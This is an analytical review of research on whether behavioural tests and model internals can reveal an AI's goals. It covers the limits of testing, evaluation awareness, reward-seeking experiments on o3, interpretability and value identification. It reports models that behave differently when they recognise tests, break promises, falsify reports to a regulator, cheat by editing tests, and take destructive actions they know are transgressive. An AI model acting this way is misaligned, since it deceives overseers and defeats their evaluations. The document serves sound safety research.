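Passing a test does not prove that a model has good values, because a model with bad values might pass the same test. Passing a well-designed test can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a particular bad goal. Evidence from inside a model can help researchers choose between explanations that fit the same transcripts, but they need further assumptions to decide which internal states are goals.

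### What a clean record leaves open

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing as a problem of identifiability. An *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark, together with the conversations it can produce. A hypothesis $\theta$ about a model's alignment specifies how the model would act in every possible conversation. The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that assigns each possible test result the same probability as the true hypothesis does.

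A model may also be *evaluation-aware*, meaning that its behaviour depends on a signal $Z$ that carries information about the regime, such as a standard safety notice at the top of the prompt. A habit that happens to depend on the prompt's formatting also counts, even if the model never thinks "this is a test".

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions. The tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of conversations. The model is flexible enough to act on the signal. And there are two hypotheses that agree in every tested conversation but disagree in some others. It follows that no test within that regime can show which of the two is true. The proof writes out the probability of a test conversation $h$, in which the tester sends messages $o_i$ and the model replies with $a_i$:

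$$P_\theta(h) = \sum_z P(z|E) \prod_i P(o_i|h_{i-1})\,\pi_\theta(a_i|h_{i-1}, o_i, z)$$

Here $E$ is the regime and $h_{i-1}$ is the conversation so far. Only the last factor depends on the hypothesis. If two hypotheses predict the same replies throughout the test, they assign the same probability to every test conversation.

The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the theorem is more a precise description of the problem than a surprising discovery. The rival hypotheses predict different behaviour outside the test, just as the two mice behaved differently outside the corridor. The theorem is therefore about finite records of behaviour, and does not refute the claim that values supervene on the full policy.

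Agents that behave alike in tests can behave very differently outside them. In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro had agents cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge during tests, but appeared only half the time in ordinary use. One agent avoided lava everywhere. Another had the goal of taking as few steps as possible, and kept to the safe path only where there were plenty of guardrails. The first agent's failure rate was 0.009 per cent in tests and 0.024 per cent in ordinary use, while the second's rose from 0.008 to 48.4 per cent.

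A third kind of agent might have a decent goal but poor skills. It would need the guardrails to find its way and would fall in without them. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers this agent too, since during the test nobody could distinguish it from the step-saver.

A finite record can still be good evidence if it is representative. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 conversations at random from a model's real work and finds no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the tester can be fairly confident that misbehaviour is rarer than that. This reasoning fails when the model can tell test conversations from real ones. It also doesn't cover situations too rare to appear in the sample, such as an unlocked server that the model could take over.

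Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how much difference a clue can make. Let $V$ be the largest gap between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in use. Let $I(Z;R)$ be the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the signal carries about which of the two settings the model is in. If both settings are equally common,

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If the clue points to the right setting 55 per cent of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most 0.10. A model that misbehaved whenever the clue pointed to real use would reach that limit, but it would misbehave in 45 per cent of tests as well as 55 per cent of real conversations, so testers would easily catch it. A model can behave well in every test and badly in use only if it has a clue that never appears in tests, such as the missing guardrails. If the clue is always right, the formula sets no limit.

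Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model whose behaviour depends on whether it sees an explicit sign of evaluation. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but he produced it on purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often one would arise by accident. Without that deliberate effort, training might still favour simple, consistent policies over conditional ones.

### Models that recognise tests

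Evaluation awareness is common in recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures must be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra independently, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

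Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* describes a method that recreates real conditions of use as closely as possible. GPT-5.2 recognised the older tests as tests with a probability of 99.72 per cent, and the new method lowered that rate sharply. When OpenAI compared the method's predictions with what happened after release, the predicted and actual frequencies differed by a factor of ten or more for only one form of misbehaviour, a way of gaming rewards in GPT-5.4.

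How well a model separates tests from real use is more informative than what share of tests it recognises, and a developer can measure it only by looking at real use as well as tests. A model that took every conversation for a test would recognise every test, but its suspicion wouldn't indicate which conversations were real, so by Santos-Grueiro's formula it couldn't behave differently in the two settings.

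### The case for more behavioural testing

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that uninformative tests should be fixed by testing behaviour better. Their complaint is that agents can get the same score by behaving differently. Two negotiators may win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. Two customer-service agents may get the same satisfaction ratings, although one listens to each complaint and the other hands out refunds immediately. A tester could distinguish the customer-service agents by varying how complicated the complaints are, since an agent following a script would respond to all of them in the same way.

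Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test in terms of identification. Let $M(\pi)$ be an agent's score and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the property of interest, such as its strategy or its alignment. When two agents have the same score but differ in $\phi$, the tester needs a further measurement $B$, taken from how the agents act, such that

$$\phi(\pi_A) \ne \phi(\pi_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_A) \ne B(\pi_B)$$

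This is a supervenience claim, meaning that agents cannot differ in $\phi$ without differing in $B$. The definition also makes $\phi$ a function of the policy $\pi$, so it assumes that alignment supervenes on the policy. A representationalist would reject that assumption. Someone who only wants to know what an agent will do has little reason to object to it, but would still need to find a $B$ that works.

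The examples in *Position* show how much testers can learn by changing the environment. In one case, researchers compared walking robots controlled by trained neural networks with robots controlled by simple oscillators, which don't use sensor data. Both kinds did about equally well on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, but the oscillators kept working. Cherep and colleagues want similar experiments for language-model agents. For example, a tester could alter the prices and ratings on a shopping site to see which affect an agent's choices.

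Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't count against this programme, because it assumes a fixed testing regime and Cherep and colleagues propose changing the regime. A tester who suspects that an agent relies on guardrails can remove them. But the tester has to suspect the right thing, and any finite set of tests leaves some hypotheses untested. *Giving AIs safe motivations* suggests, more optimistically, that AI systems could do much of the work, which would allow a far larger "behavioral science" of AI than human testers could manage.

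### Two goals that recommend the same action

Suppose a coding model honestly reports that it can't finish a task. Its goal may be to do what its developers want, or to do what is rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues built a test to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

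A capable model may recognise that it is being tested if the prompt just says that the grader wants one thing and users want another. When the researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code in the style that users supposedly preferred. So they instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles, style guides and company memos. These described an invented world in which the grader preferred, for example, single quotation marks in code. The documents never described how AI models behaved, because a model might have copied that behaviour.

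Changing one belief at a time was not enough. In an early experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes may similarly infer that users like it. The final method therefore teaches one copy of the model that the grader wants $f$ and the leadership wants the opposite, and teaches a second copy the reverse. The researchers then compare how often the two copies do $f$.

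They express the comparison in log-odds, and noisy rationality gives this a simple interpretation. Let $v$ be how attractive a model finds $f$ in itself, $g$ the weight it gives the grader's wishes, and $d$ the weight it gives the leadership's. With a noise level of 1, the log-odds of doing $f$ are $v + g - d$ in the first copy and $v - g + d$ in the second, so

$$\text{gap} = (v + g - d) - (v - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

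The model's own preference for $f$ cancels out, so the gap measures only how much more weight the model gives the grader than the leadership. It can't show whether the model ignores its developers completely or just gives them less weight.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can then complete its coding assignment only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

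| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It stopped lying when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second task, about falsifying reports to a regulator.

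Averaged over 14 sets of tasks involving harmless choices of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training no matter which authority opposed it, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets and uncertain in the other two.

Nobody knows the true goals of o3, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose goals they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this model had only partly learned its goal, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had moved it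 towards users. That is plausible, but an auditor who got the same result from an unfamiliar model could not tell that it was misleading.

A better check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. None of the invented documents mentioned cheating on tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned to care more about graders in general.

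The method assumes that the documents change the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. It also assumes that the model's idea of a grader matches the one in the documents, and that the model doesn't detect that the belief was planted. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the training hadn't worked. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run.

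The experiment resembles the retraining of the two assistants with the same policy, where changing a belief but not the desire exposed a difference that no prompt could reveal. The experiment doesn't show which desire is basic, though. A model would follow the grader whether it valued approval for its own sake or wanted approval only to keep its goals from being changed. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking. Telling them apart would require varying another belief, such as whether a high score protects the model from retraining.

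Samuel Marks and colleagues had used the same kind of training in their 2025 work on auditing language models for hidden objectives. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team gave a model beliefs about what *reward models* (learned graders) prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. So a developer can also use false beliefs to create a hidden objective. Because the developer knows what the objective is, auditors' findings can be checked against it.

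### What a model writes while it thinks

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides evidence that a final answer doesn't. In an example OpenAI published, a model deciding how to answer a survey about power-seeking wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation." A reader could suspect reward-seeking from that transcript alone, without running an experiment.

Transcripts that don't mention grading are harder to interpret. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so they took some of those actions without writing about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training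 episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

### Reading attitudes from the mechanism

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read a system's attitudes from its mechanisms. An attitude here is a relation, such as believing or wanting, to a proposition, such as that the market will crash. Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers would also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since expecting a war is very different from wanting one.

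The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running list of a system's important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis started from all the physical facts about Karl, and Chalmers likewise allows the interpreter to use far more than behaviour. For a neural network, that would include its weights, internal activity, history and relevant facts about its surroundings.

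To get from these facts to attitudes, the interpreter needs a theory of what makes an internal state represent something. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories. The *information* principle is that a state represents what it reliably occurs with. If a group of artificial neurons is active when there is a cat in the picture, that activity may represent cats. The *use* principle is that a state represents what its effects are directed at. If strengthening the activity makes a robot look for cats, that is also evidence that it represents cats. Chalmers notes that few people expect either principle to be enough alone.

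Researchers apply the first principle with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact about the world from a network's internal activity. They apply the second by altering the activity and watching what changes. One team did both with a network that had learned the board game Othello. Their probes could predict whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that fit a board with a white piece on that square.

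Probes work better for beliefs than for goals because researchers need examples with known answers to train them. In Othello, researchers can get those answers from the board. For goals, they would need a collection of models whose goals they already knew. Another technique, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a network's activity into millions of simpler features without labelled examples. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening this feature made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. But Chalmers points out that such features mostly correspond to concepts. The technique also found a feature for sycophancy, and it's unclear whether that feature represents a goal of flattering people or is just active when the model flatters someone.

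Researchers have made some progress on states closer to goals. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently according to how easy they are to cheat in. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This satisfies both of Chalmers's principles, so it is good evidence that the model represents its grader and acts on that representation. It is weaker evidence that the model wants to please the grader, because a student who wants to learn also keeps the exam in mind and would probably get lower marks otherwise.

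Chalmers notes that many philosophers think what a mental state represents depends partly on its surroundings, so that a person's thoughts are about water only because there is water where that person lives. If so, two models with identical weights could have different beliefs and goals because they had dealt with different things. To get around this in practice, Chalmers describes an attitude more generally, as being about "the clear liquid around here."

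### An agent lost in a maze

An agent that fails to reach a goal may have been pursuing a different goal, or it may have got lost. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared an agent's moves with its internal map to try to tell these apart. The researchers told the agent, an open language model called GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square and showed it the whole maze as text before every step.

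The agent's moves got worse in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but not when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always fetched the key. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. An observer could say that the agent has a slight desire for keys. The researchers suspect that it learned a habit from text about games, where keys usually help a player to progress. Its behaviour in these mazes fits both descriptions.

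The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. The reconstructed maps usually showed the agent and the goal near their true positions, with blurred outlines, but often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best move on each map and compared it with the agent's actual move.

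| Density of walls | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that were best on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over all maze sizes, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were the best ones on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. The study concludes that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

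This is a sensible way to separate beliefs from goals, but the result is weaker than it looks. The real maze predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed map did, which is odd if the map shows what the agent believed. The researchers think this happened because they had reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct. Even a wrong map will make some mistakes look correct by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to any given square.

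The map may not guide the agent's choices, either. The researchers replaced parts of the agent's internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's moves changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing single layers at the points where the probes had found the map had no effect. So there is good evidence that the map meets the information principle, but little that it meets the use principle.

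Probing also partly revealed the agent's plans. After the agent had reasoned about its next step, a probe predicted that step correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Predictions of five steps in a row were correct at best 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the goal because they had put it in the prompt. They used the agent's internals to find out what it believed and planned. An auditor looking for a hidden goal has to work without knowing the goal beforehand.

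### Deciding which part is the goal

Armstrong has argued that even complete access to an agent's internals would not be enough to determine its values without further assumptions. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge covers only the agent's full policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that produces it. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes what the parts of the algorithm mean, for example that one part holds beliefs and another holds preferences. Many algorithms can produce the same policy, and there are many ways to label the parts of one algorithm.

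Chalmers's simplest example of a system with something like attitudes is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Suppose an engineer opens it and finds two stored numbers, 60 and 70, and a rule that turns on the heating whenever the first is lower than the second. The engineer could say that the thermostat believes the room is at 60 and wants 70. The engineer could also swap the labels and say that it believes the room is at 70, wants 60, and always does the opposite of what would help. A third option is to say that the whole device is a mechanism for choosing actions and has no goals. This last description corresponds to indifferent Nora, and Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity would tend to favour it because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

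These alternatives sound perverse because people expect beliefs to follow the world and goals to stay fairly steady. The first number changes whenever the room gets warmer or cooler, and the second changes only when somebody turns the dial, so people would call the first a belief and the second a goal. Armstrong accepts that assumptions like these rule out many bad labellings, but he argues that somebody has to add them because the wiring doesn't include a definition of "goal."

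Armstrong argues that the simplest way to divide a mind into parts need not put everything we call a preference in one part. He is answering the view that we can find the right division because it makes a system easier to describe. For example, when two hockey teams change ends, a description that separates what each team is trying to do from how it plays needs only one correction. Armstrong leaves open whether a few assumptions would be enough to find a person's preferences, or whether preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled.

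Still, access to internals weakens the case that any goal fits any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's decompositions of one policy differ only in what the planner would do with another reward function. An engineer can try to swap the reward function, which an outside observer can't do. If lowering the stored 70 to 50 switches off the heating, the number affects behaviour, and the description without goals is much less appealing. The experiment can't rule out the reversed labels, because they predict the same result. To exclude them, the engineer need only assume that agents usually move towards what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute.

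Internals could also help explain why a model refuses a dangerous request made directly but complies when it is part of a story. If the model's representation of harm is missing while it reads the story, it has probably failed to recognise the request as harmful. If the representation is present and the model complies anyway, a mistake about the facts is an unlikely explanation. In a case of the second kind, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

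That finding rules out one explanation but leaves several. The model may care about the rules but care more about finishing the user's task. It may have learned which actions people call transgressive and not mind taking them. Or training may have given it a strong habit of pressing on that overrides a real concern, just as parties override the weak-willed salad lover's taste for salad. Researchers might eventually trace every signal that pushed the model towards the action or held it back, but they would still have to decide which signals express the model's values and which are errors in pursuing them.
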